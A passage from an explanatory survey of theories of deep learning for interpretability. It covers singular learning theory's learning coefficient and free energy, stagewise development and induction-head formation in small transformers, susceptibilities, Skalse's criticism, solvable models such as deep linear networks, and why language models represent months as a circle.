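λ also depends on what there is to learn. The experiments in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) confirmed, for a simple family of small networks, that λ rises as the true function becomes more complex relative to the model.

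### Free energy and generalisation error

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, in which the learner does not settle on one set of weights. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution over all possible weights, and multiplies the prior probability of each setting by exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. The result, once rescaled to add up to 1, is the *posterior*. The *free energy* F of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of the region's total before rescaling, so the posterior favours regions with low free energy. For large n,

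F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region. The formula follows from the volume law. A setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the lowest has almost no influence, because the factor exp(−nL) suppresses it. The settings that matter fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total is about exp(−nL) · n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is the formula. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, which include the effects of the prior and the multiplicity.

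For a regular model, λ log n becomes (d/2) log n, and the formula is the *Bayesian information criterion*, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a popular essay by Jesse Hoogland, explains that this criterion does not apply to neural networks. For example, the small Inception network in the random-label experiment had 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 images, so its penalty would be about 8.9 million nats. Guessing every label gives a total loss of only about 115,000 nats, so the criterion would always rank guessing above the network. In a singular model, the penalty depends on λ, which can be far below half the number of weights.

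The formula also gives the Bayesian learner's error on new data. One more training example raises λ log n by about λ/n, which is the expected extra loss on that example, above the lowest loss the model can reach. With λ = 500 and 50,000 training examples, the extra loss would be about 0.01 nats. The result holds for predictions averaged over the posterior, and only for data from the same source as the training data.

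### Why learning should come in stages

Suppose a model has two solutions. The rough one has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and the accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. Their free energies are as follows.

| Training examples n | Rough solution | Accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 435.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,360.5 |
| 45,000 | 4,553.6 | 4,585.7 |
| 50,000 | 5,054.1 | 5,041.0 |
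| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,575.6 |

The accurate solution becomes more probable than the rough one once its reduction in loss, 0.01n, exceeds its extra complexity, 45 log n, which happens at about 49,000 examples. The switch is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. The odds favour the rough solution by about 90 trillion to one at 45,000 examples, but favour the accurate one by about half a million to one at 50,000.

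A Bayesian learner with many possible solutions should therefore stay near one of them for a long time and then jump to a more complex, more accurate one. If two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with lower λ at any large n. *Patterning* (2026) describes this in terms of mechanisms, with λ determining which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same idea to grokking.

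The theory describes stages in Bayesian learning as the number of examples, n, grows, whereas real training proceeds in steps of gradient descent, usually on small random batches of data. No theorem shows that the same stages occur in both. The main evidence that they do is an experiment by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated λ jumped at these switches.

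### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for only a few kinds of network. Miki Aoyagi did so for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear steps. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on λ for three-layer networks with smooth non-linear steps. For networks like language models, researchers have to estimate λ.

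Lau and colleagues defined a *local* learning coefficient, which applies the volume law to a small neighbourhood of one set of trained weights w*. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

The samples come from a random walk that starts at w*. At each step, the sampler uses the gradient on a small batch of data to move the weights a little downhill, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. If the solution is degenerate, the noise mostly moves the weights in directions that barely affect the loss, so the average loss stays close to its value at w* and the estimate is low.

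One can check this by hand for a single weight. If the loss is w², the average loss of the samples is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives a coefficient of 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the coefficient is 1/4. For a network trained on 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss would mean a coefficient of about 46.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and its estimates closely matched Aoyagi's exact values. They also tested it on ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) led to higher test accuracy and lower estimates of λ, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. This fits the theory, but nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so the estimates can't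 be checked against it.

Estimates of λ can be wrong for several reasons. The theory defines λ at a minimum of the loss, but researchers usually apply the estimator in the middle of training, when the weights are probably not at one. The estimate also depends on the step size, the number of samples and the strength of the pull towards w*. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate in transformers, but have reason to think that the estimates rank them correctly. Interpretability researchers can do a good deal with a correct ranking, because they mostly compare parts of one network or moments in one training run.

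### Stages in small transformers

*Developmental interpretability* is the attempt to understand a network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. Much of this work comes from the research organisation Timaeus and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works with it. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the estimated λ shows when structure forms.

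They trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights, and estimated λ throughout training. They smoothed the resulting curve and used its plateaus to divide training into stages, without using knowledge of what the network was learning. They then checked each stage for changes inside the network.

| Training steps | What changes in the language model |
|---|---|
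| 0 to 900 | It learns which token tends to follow each token |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens, and starts to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two second-layer heads become *induction heads* |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. It depends on the previous-token heads, so the third and fourth stages build two halves of one circuit. In the second stage, the heads already began to read from and write to a shared part of the activations, before the circuit had any measurable effect on outputs or attention.

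Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, the λ curve can be computed without knowing the algorithm the network finally learns. But it only identifies a period of training in which something changed, and the researchers had to use other methods to find out what. They did not establish that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, and leave that to future work.

λ sometimes fell, as it did in the third stage of the language model. The worked trade-off explains only rises, in which the learner accepts more complexity for lower loss. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theory of these stages as an open problem.

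The largest falls in λ came in the second experiment, where a transformer with about 50,000 weights was trained to predict the next output of a random linear rule from example pairs of inputs and outputs. After 40,000 steps, λ fell while predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in the last normalisation layer (which rescales the activations) had dropped to zero, so the network's predictions depended on only a handful of values.

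This network became simpler by the theory's measure as it became worse out of distribution. This is consistent with the λ/n formula, which applies only to data from the same source as the training data. In the toy network, the correct rule and the faulty one also have the same learning coefficient, because the thousands-place weights add nothing to λ whether they are at zero or at +3.

### From whole networks to attention heads

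A single number for the whole network cannot show where a change happened, so Wang and colleagues *refined* the coefficient in two ways. To measure the complexity of a single attention head, they let the sampler move only that head's weights. They also measured the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of on the whole training distribution.

They applied this to the 16 heads of the same small language model. Heads of the same type, such as induction heads or previous-token heads, had similar λ curves over training, and standard clustering algorithms recovered the types from the curves. In the second layer, heads that memorise many common word sequences ended with higher coefficients than heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets. Among the memorising heads, those that had memorised more sequences had higher coefficients.

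This result is relevant to the choice between programs and heuristics. It suggests that λ can be used to distinguish a head with a compact rule from one with a long list, at least among eight heads in one layer, without first working out what the rule or the list is.

The second refinement led Wang and colleagues to a prediction about the two induction heads. The heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code, so the researchers inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these passages contained more punctuation and syntax. The prediction was qualitative, but it came from the geometry and an independent method confirmed it.

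### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed another tool from physics, the *susceptibility*. Physicists learn about the inside of a magnet by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response. The susceptibility is the response per unit of field. For a network, the equivalent of the field is a small change in the training data, such as a slightly larger share of legal text.

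Let h be the share of the new text, and let φ be the rise in loss when only one head's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues proved that it equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the original text. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together across samples of the weights. Nobody has to retrain the network on the new mixture. The researchers sample noisy weights around the trained network once and record how the two quantities vary.

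The same calculation works for a single token in its context. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative value means that when a disturbance to the head damages the model overall, it also tends to make that token less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

They computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, again in the 3-million-weight model, and used principal component analysis to look for the main patterns of variation. The patterns separated the induction heads from the heads that memorise word sequences. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes this as a link between induction patterns in the text and the induction circuit in the model.

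A single pattern accounted for 95.34% of the variation in susceptibilities in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, so most of what distinguishes the heads must lie in the small remainder. The susceptibilities also had almost no correlation with the effect of ablating a head on the same token. Baker and colleagues count this in the method's favour, because it shows that susceptibilities are not redundant. But it also means that ablation, the field's usual check on whether a head matters for a prediction, offers little support for any single susceptibility value.

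The wider aim is to trace how patterns in the data become structure in the network, and how that structure determines behaviour on new inputs. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues set out this agenda in their 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, arguing that AI alignment depends on it. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares the present situation to the early history of steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters. *Patterning* proposes to use the link between data and structure in reverse, by choosing training data to produce a desired structure.

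### Compressibility and programs

The description-length theorem assumes that a model can be compressed, and singular learning theory offers a reason why. When many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, a description of the model doesn't need to give their values precisely.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this exact for a sender who wants to transmit n examples to a receiver with the same model. The sender first describes a solution and then uses it to encode the data. They assume that the model can represent the true distribution, and their code gives shorter descriptions to solutions that fill a larger volume of weights. Compared with a sender who knew the true distribution, the extra cost is

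λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded. The leading term is the complexity penalty in the free energy.

They then tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of levels and measured how few levels they could use before the model's loss rose by 0.5. For many checkpoints of each model, the required number of levels increased linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

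This supports the estimates at a scale where no exact values exist, but less strongly than the figure suggests. The points on each line are checkpoints from a single training run, and both quantities rise during training. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, address Furman's question about discrete programs more directly. They modify Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that a machine follows each possible instruction with some probability. These *noisy* machines form a continuous space. An ordinary program is a point in that space where every instruction is certain, and they claim that such points are typically highly degenerate.

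They also connect the geometry around a program to how the program works. One example is a machine that corrects errors as it runs. Because it can absorb small faults in its instructions, the loss rises more slowly around it, as w⁴ rises more slowly than w² near zero, and this puts an upper limit on λ. In another example, a program handles different parts of its input along independent paths, and the geometry reflects this separation.

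This result is the clearest available explanation of how a program can exist in a continuous space, as a particular kind of singular point. It also shows that two programs with the same outputs could differ in the geometry of the loss around them, which is the kind of difference interpretability needs. But the result is about noisy Turing machines, and no one has yet shown that the weights of a trained network contain such points.

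### A test against a known circuit

Most of these methods have been checked most closely in very small models. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite as the largest applications the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia and a 9-billion-weight reward model (a model that scores the outputs of other models). They note that nobody had compared the geometry with a mechanism established by other means at this scale.

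They studied how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, closes nested brackets correctly. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit with five stages. Then they measured the local geometry of the loss for each of 144 components, including the attention heads, at 154 training checkpoints. If a component takes on more of the computation, ablating it should do more damage, and the loss should rise more steeply when its weights change.

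Changes in average steepness between adjacent checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of ablation, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is of little use for identifying which component is changing. The number of constrained directions in a component, which is closer to λ, was more specific. It tracked changes in ablation effects across components generally, but not the growth of components already in the circuit. The network was also an imperfect test case, because it predicted the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time when there were four types of bracket.

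Ji and colleagues also found that, at standard settings, the usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained solution. A pull towards that solution strong enough to prevent this made the samples reflect only the prior, not the data. Existing estimates for large models may therefore measure how a network responds to fairly large disturbances. That could still be a useful measure of complexity, and it might help to explain why the estimates agree so well with rounding, which is another large disturbance. But it would not be the λ in Watanabe's theorems, which is defined in the limit of small disturbances.

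### Skalse's criticism

In the best-known criticism of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) accepts the theorems but denies that they explain generalisation. Skalse argues that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any smooth map, including those of learners that generalise badly. On this view, the λ/n formula implies good generalisation only relative to the learner's own prior, which is of little use unless that prior suits the problems we face.

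Skalse's example is a learner that fits polynomials up to x⁴ with 15 weights. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant, which is a product of five. A product of many weights can be zero in many ways, so he concludes that x⁴ has a lower λ than the constant function 1 and that the learner will be biased towards x⁴.

The example needs a small correction, because λ is 5/2 whichever function is the truth, and only the multiplicity differs. A simpler learner, which computes θ₁³ + θ₂x² with weights θ₁ and θ₂, illustrates the point correctly. When the truth is the constant 1, each weight adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 1. When the truth is x², θ₁ has to be near zero, where its contribution to the loss grows like θ₁⁶ and adds only 1/6 to λ. This makes λ 2/3, so the learner needs fewer examples to learn x² than to learn the constant.

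In a reply to the essay, Murfet agreed that such examples exist. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more weights than it needs can generalise at all. But he conceded that it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on the data we care about, and that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

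Murfet still sees progress on the second puzzle, because the theory reduces it to the question of why networks trained on natural data have low λ. The mathematician Patrick Forré objected that the theory does not ignore the prior and the parameter-function map, since λ depends on both. This is correct, but it does not answer Skalse's criticism. Skalse wants to know why neural networks have good maps, and the theory covers only what follows from a given map.

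Another commenter answered with an example. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and a network with four is learning them. The fourth neuron is spare, so the larger network's weights can move in extra directions without changing the function it computes. A true function that a smaller network can compute therefore has a lower λ. Skalse accepts that low λ and simplicity probably go together in neural networks. He argues that once we assume this, the bias of the parameter-function map already explains generalisation and Watanabe's theory adds nothing. That seems too quick, because the map's bias concerns whole functions, while λ can be estimated for a single head in a trained network.

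A common objection to singular learning theory is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. Skalse does not share this objection because he thinks the two behave similarly in practice, but Murfet is more worried about it. Researchers partly avoid the problem by treating the region around the current weights as a small Bayesian model of its own, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does. This lets them describe a network that training has already produced, but it does not explain why training led to those weights.

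Skalse and Murfet both have doubts about the limit of infinite data. The reason, which Dmitry Vaintrob gives in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that the error of the large-n formula can be enormous at realistic amounts of data when a network has very many weights. Murfet answers that only experiments can show how well the formula works, and that it has worked surprisingly well in small models.

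### What interpretability gains

In the same exchange, Murfet said that he saw the theory's value less in explaining generalisation than in understanding sudden changes and emerging structure. The experiments support this view. The theory has grounded interpretability mainly by providing definitions of the complexity of a network or a head, a stage of training, and a component's response to data, all based on the mathematics of learning rather than an interpreter's preferences. It has also led to a few successful qualitative predictions, such as the induction head that specialises in code. Researchers have not yet derived from it the assumptions that interpretability relies on, such as the idea that features are directions.

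λ also does not settle which explanation of a network is right, because it is a property of the weights, and the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR network all describe the same weights. A refined coefficient could show that one unit is more tightly constrained than another, but not whether a unit computes "not P" or "Q and not P". The theory could help earlier, by predicting which weights training will reach, but it would have to describe gradient descent to do so.

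## Theories of training that predict which mechanisms form

*Learning mechanics* is the most ambitious attempt to describe gradient descent itself. Simon and colleagues proposed the name in April 2026, arguing that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging. They model the theory on mechanics in physics, with gradients moving a network through the space of its possible weights as forces move an object through physical space. It would use the architecture, data, loss and update rule to predict measurable quantities, mostly averages over many weights or examples. The theory of gases similarly predicts pressure without following individual molecules.

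The paper offers five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. Others become simple in the limit of infinite size. Certain averages follow simple empirical laws. Test loss, for example, falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of weights or the computing power. Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with network size, so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. Networks with different architectures and training data often develop similar internal representations, which suggests a common cause.

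Work on very wide networks is especially relevant to interpretability because it shows that a network can learn a task without learning features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers scaled the large network's output down, its weights had to grow a lot, and its neurons turned towards the three directions that the small network used. Theorists call this *rich* training. When they scaled the output up, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. In this *lazy* regime, an interpreter would find little in the weights except their random starting values.

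### Physics for interpretability's biology

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and interpretability to be its biology. They concede that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. For example, a scaling law can predict a language model's loss without describing what the model has learned about grammar or chemistry.

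An online response, *Quick Paper Review*, raises this as an objection. The reviewer thinks the paper makes a better case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful, and sees "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". The reviewer also complains that the field has mostly explained results people already knew. The field's main practical success is the rule for transferring learning rates, which simpler reasoning can also produce.

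The objection is right about scaling laws but too strong for learning mechanics as a whole. Within that field, Morwani, Kunin and others derived the waves in the weights of networks trained on modular addition. The approach can therefore account for individual mechanisms in at least one case, although researchers had already found that mechanism by inspection.

The paper also proposes to formalise the four assumptions about features and circuits that interpretability relies on. Each has cases that strain it.

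| Assumption | Meaning | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | A feature is a direction in the activations | Language models arrange the months in a circle |
| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies particular parts of the network | In one small language model, the heads in each layer mostly respond to changes in the data in the same way |
| Sparsity | Only a few features or circuits matter on any one input | A network that adds modulo 113 uses all its key frequencies on every pair |
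| Compositionality | Complex computations consist of simpler ones | A network that memorises random labels has no simpler rule to build on |

Two of the paper's open questions also bear on these assumptions. One is whether training minimises some measure of complexity among the functions with low loss, and if so, which measure. Candidates include program length, circuit size and the norm of the weights, but theorists have precise answers only in special settings, such as modular addition, where they have a margin theorem. Simon and colleagues also ask whether sparse features and circuits would emerge as the solution to this minimisation problem. If they did, interpretability researchers could derive what to look for.

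The other question is how to define a feature. Theorists agree that *feature learning* requires, at minimum, that the activations for a given input change from their starting values. That condition is precise, but it does not identify any particular feature.

### The deep linear network

The best-known solvable model is the deep linear network, which has several layers, all of them linear. With two layers, it computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. It can only compute functions that a single linear layer could, but it learns them differently. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

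Suppose a network has to learn the properties of two birds and two trees. Each item has its own input switch, and each property has its own output. An output of 1 means the item has the property, −1 means it does not, and 0 means the property does not apply.

| | Canary | Robin | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has wings | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sings | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Moves about | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
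| Is yellow | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has needles | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits this table into *modes*, each of which pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties. One mode separates birds from trees, another the canary from the robin, and a third the oak from the pine. A mode's strength s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. The bird–tree mode has strength 3.46 because three properties share it, and the other two modes each have strength 1.41.

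Let a be the weight that links a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight that links the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network has fully learned the mode when the product ab equals s. For very small steps, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is time and τ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start equal, the product u = ab follows

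τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, then it levels off as it approaches s. Learning a mode therefore takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. If u starts at 0.001, the network is halfway to learning the bird–tree mode at 1.2τ and the other modes at 2.6τ. At 1.5τ, it has learned 90% of the difference between birds and trees but only 5% of the difference between a canary and a robin, so its outputs for the two birds are nearly the same.

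This order depends on depth. In a network with one layer of weights that start at zero, the equation is τ dw/dt = s − w, and every mode is half learned at 0.7τ. Adding a second layer produces both the order and the long flat stretches between sudden improvements.

The exact formulas require uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that already line up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues compared the formulas with simulations that started from small random weights. The task had 32 items, each with 1,000 properties that followed a branching tree of categories. The formulas described a linear network closely and a network with a non-linear step reasonably well. But the researchers warned that the agreement with non-linear networks probably depends on the task.

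The linear network model predicts what a network represents at each stage of training. It also represents each mode as a direction in the hidden layer, which can involve many neurons. This isn't evidence that networks in general use linear representations, because a linear network can't represent anything in another way. Linear networks also can't compute XOR or look up an earlier word, so a theory of circuits needs a non-linear model.

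### How induction heads form

The induction head is a circuit that completes repeated patterns in text. Theorists have studied its formation more closely than that of any other circuit in language models. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied it in a transformer with two attention layers of one head each. The network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and must then label a ninth item that belongs to the same class as at least one of the eight.

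The network can solve this by memorising which label goes with which class, or by finding the matching item in the sequence and copying its label. The copying takes four steps:

1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it.
2. The network writes that item's content into a spare part of the label's activations.
3. In the second layer, the final item attends to the label whose spare part matches its own content.
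4. The network copies that label to the output.

If the items belong to new classes, the network has to copy a label from the sequence. Reddy found that accuracy on such sequences first rises slowly and then jumps. During the slow rise, the network learns to pick at random from the eight labels in the sequence rather than from all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. At the jump, the attention patterns of steps 1 and 3 appear together.

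Reddy explains the jump by how the steps depend on one another. The output depends on the second layer's attention, which depends on what the first layer has copied. Attention scores also pass through an exponential. If 16 tokens have equal scores, each gets only 6% of the attention, so the second layer has almost nothing useful to match. A token whose score is 3 higher than the others gets 57%, and one whose score is 6 higher gets 96%. The dependence between layers is similar to that in the deep linear network, where each weight slows the other's growth until both have grown.

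To test this account, Reddy replaced the attention layers with a model that has three adjustable strengths, and it showed the same jump. The jump still occurred when Reddy fixed one strength at zero. That strength controlled how much the final item attends to labels in general, which had seemed a natural step towards attending to the right label. The remaining two strengths and a classifier also reproduced how the data determine which solution the network learns. More classes and more variation within each class favour copying by making memorising harder. More matching examples in each sequence also favour copying.

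Reddy suggests that the network learns both solutions independently, at different speeds, until the loss is near zero. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) also explains which solution the network adopts by how fast it learns each one. In the circuit-efficiency account of grokking, by contrast, the network ends up using the more efficient solution, even if it learns that solution later.

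### A proof that gradient descent finds the circuit

Reddy's small model has the circuit built in, but Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent finds the circuit in a simplified transformer. In the simplest version of their task, each training sequence has its own random rule for which symbol tends to follow which. The network has to work out the rule from the sequence to predict the next symbol. An induction head can do this by looking at what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

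The central step of the proof is a calculation of the first layer's gradient. Apart from a small error, the push to attend from position i to an earlier position j depends on

g = average over rules of Σ [π(s′|s)/μ(s′)] · P(s at j, s′ at i) − 1

Here π(s′|s) is the probability that s′ follows s under the sequence's rule, μ(s′) is the overall frequency of s′, and P is the probability of finding s at position j and s′ at position i. The sum is over all pairs of symbols.

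In an example with two symbols, each symbol in half of the sequences repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In the other half, this probability is 0.1, so the symbols mostly alternate.

| Position attended to | g |
|---|---|
| One back | 0.64 |
| Two back | 0 |
| Three back | 0.41 |

Looking two places back helps in the repeating sequences and misleads equally in the alternating ones, so the pushes cancel. The position one back gets the strongest push, so the first layer learns to attend to it. More generally, g for the previous position equals a form of *mutual information*, which measures how much one symbol reveals about another. Under the theorem's assumptions, no other position can have a higher g, because information can only be lost as it passes along a chain. The network therefore learns the dependence in the data through gradient descent on its loss.

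The theorem also covers sequences in which a symbol depends on some other single earlier position, and in that case the first layer learns that position instead. The second layer learns to match symbols once the first layer has formed.

Nichani and colleagues then proved that the trained network generalises out of distribution. It predicts well under any new rule that gives every transition at least a certain minimum probability, even one very unlike the training rules. Few results connect training, mechanism and generalisation so completely. The guarantee holds only if symbols depend on one another in the same pattern as in training. If each symbol depended on the one two places back, a first layer trained to copy the previous symbol would copy the wrong one.

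The proof simplifies training heavily by fixing most of the weights at zero, training the two layers one after the other, and assuming unlimited data. It therefore assumes the order in which the layers form rather than predicting it. However, when the researchers trained two-layer transformers without fixing the weights, the weights settled into the predicted pattern. Transformers with several heads also learned tasks in which each symbol depends on several earlier ones, but the proof does not cover how the heads come to divide the work.

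### From small tasks to language models

Other researchers have tested how much these simplifications matter. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities and finds that three of them grow large and together form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian theory of the copying step that is closer in approach to singular learning theory. It finds that, for standard attention, loss drops suddenly at about 300 training examples.

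The time of the jump is harder to predict. On a task where the network has to recall which symbol went with which, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) fitted the waiting time with the formula

T = 0.55 · (vocabulary size)^0.79 · (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs in the sequence makes the wait 4.8 times as long, while doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The fit is very good (R² = 0.98), but the exponents come from the experiment, and the paper's theory explains the trends only qualitatively.

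No theory yet predicts when a mechanism will form in a real language model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied models with about a billion weights. The induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models trained on one collection of text, but after about 6 billion tokens in training on a different collection.

Solvable models are very different from language models. Simon and colleagues accept that building up to language models will take a long time, and hope that theories of small parts will be useful before then. The induction head is a good candidate for such a local theory because language models contain it. But the theorists already knew which circuit they had to explain, and designed tasks that require it. They have not yet predicted an undiscovered circuit in a language model.

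### Why the months form a circle

Language models represent the months of the year roughly as a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this shape from how often words appear near each other. They started with word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that assigns one vector to each word. Earlier work had shown that these vectors capture the strongest patterns in a table of associations, whose entries are approximately

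M = log [P(both words) / (P(one word) · P(other word))]

P(both words) is the probability that the two words appear near each other. An entry is positive if the words appear near each other more often than they would by chance. When the vectors have enough dimensions, multiplying the matching coordinates of two words' vectors and adding the results gives their entry in the table.

Suppose each season has an association of 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. We can reproduce these numbers as dot products by placing the seasons at the corners of a square, √2 from its centre, and adding a coordinate of 1 that all four share. The dot product is then 2 + 1 = 3 for a season with itself, 0 + 1 = 1 for neighbours and −2 + 1 = −1 for opposites, so the circular arrangement follows from the associations.

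The result depends on *translation symmetry*, which means that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. Karkada and colleagues found that this is approximately true of the text of Wikipedia. They proved that the vectors must then consist of waves around the year, as in modular addition. If associations also fade exponentially with time, the nth wave has a size proportional to

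√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly they fade, with half a year as the unit. For σ = 1, the second wave is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. The largest wave goes round once a year and produces the circle, while the smaller ones add ripples.

The theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which do not form a cycle. It also predicts how accurately a linear probe can recover a year from the largest waves. The predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and the predicted shapes also appeared inside large language models.

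The researchers then removed every association between two months from the table, and the circle still appeared in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" also depend on the time of year, so they carry enough information to put the months in order. Number words are not seasonal and could not be used to order the months. It is hard to see how anyone could have found this explanation by inspecting the month vectors alone.

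This work comes closer than any other discussed so far to deriving one of interpretability's assumptions. Related work by Korchinski and colleagues shows that yes-or-no attributes lead to parallel directions, such as those from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". Continuous attributes lead to curves. Whether a representation is linear would then depend on the kind of attribute, with known exceptions. But the proofs cover only word embeddings. In language models, context also matters. For example, the word "May" is ambiguous, and the representation of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer when the context makes the word's meaning clear. The shape of a representation also doesn't determine how the rest of the network uses it.

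### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

If the shape comes from the text, perhaps researchers should study data instead of training. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* argues that the important complexity is probably in the data, because it has been so hard to connect sophisticated theories of learning to the best language models. The commenter draws an analogy with statistical physics, where some properties, such as behaving like a gas, hardly depend on a system's details, while others, such as the force needed to fracture a particular sample of material, can depend on them closely.

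The reviewer replied that generalisation must also depend on the learner's inductive bias, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues similarly want both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it. The derivation of the circle supports this view. The symmetry comes from the text, but only a theory of how models learn embeddings could show that associations between pairs of words were the right statistic to examine.

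Nobody has identified the right statistic for most of what language models learn. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response by a researcher in the area, reports finding no satisfying theory of data so far. The closest candidate it names is a family of models in which the answer depends on a single direction in the input. These models are far too simple to describe grammar, computer code or legal argument.

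### Renormalisation and discarded detail

Every interpretation leaves out some detail, and researchers seldom know how much that detail matters. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to bound its effect using *renormalisation*, which physicists use to relate descriptions of the same system at different levels of detail.

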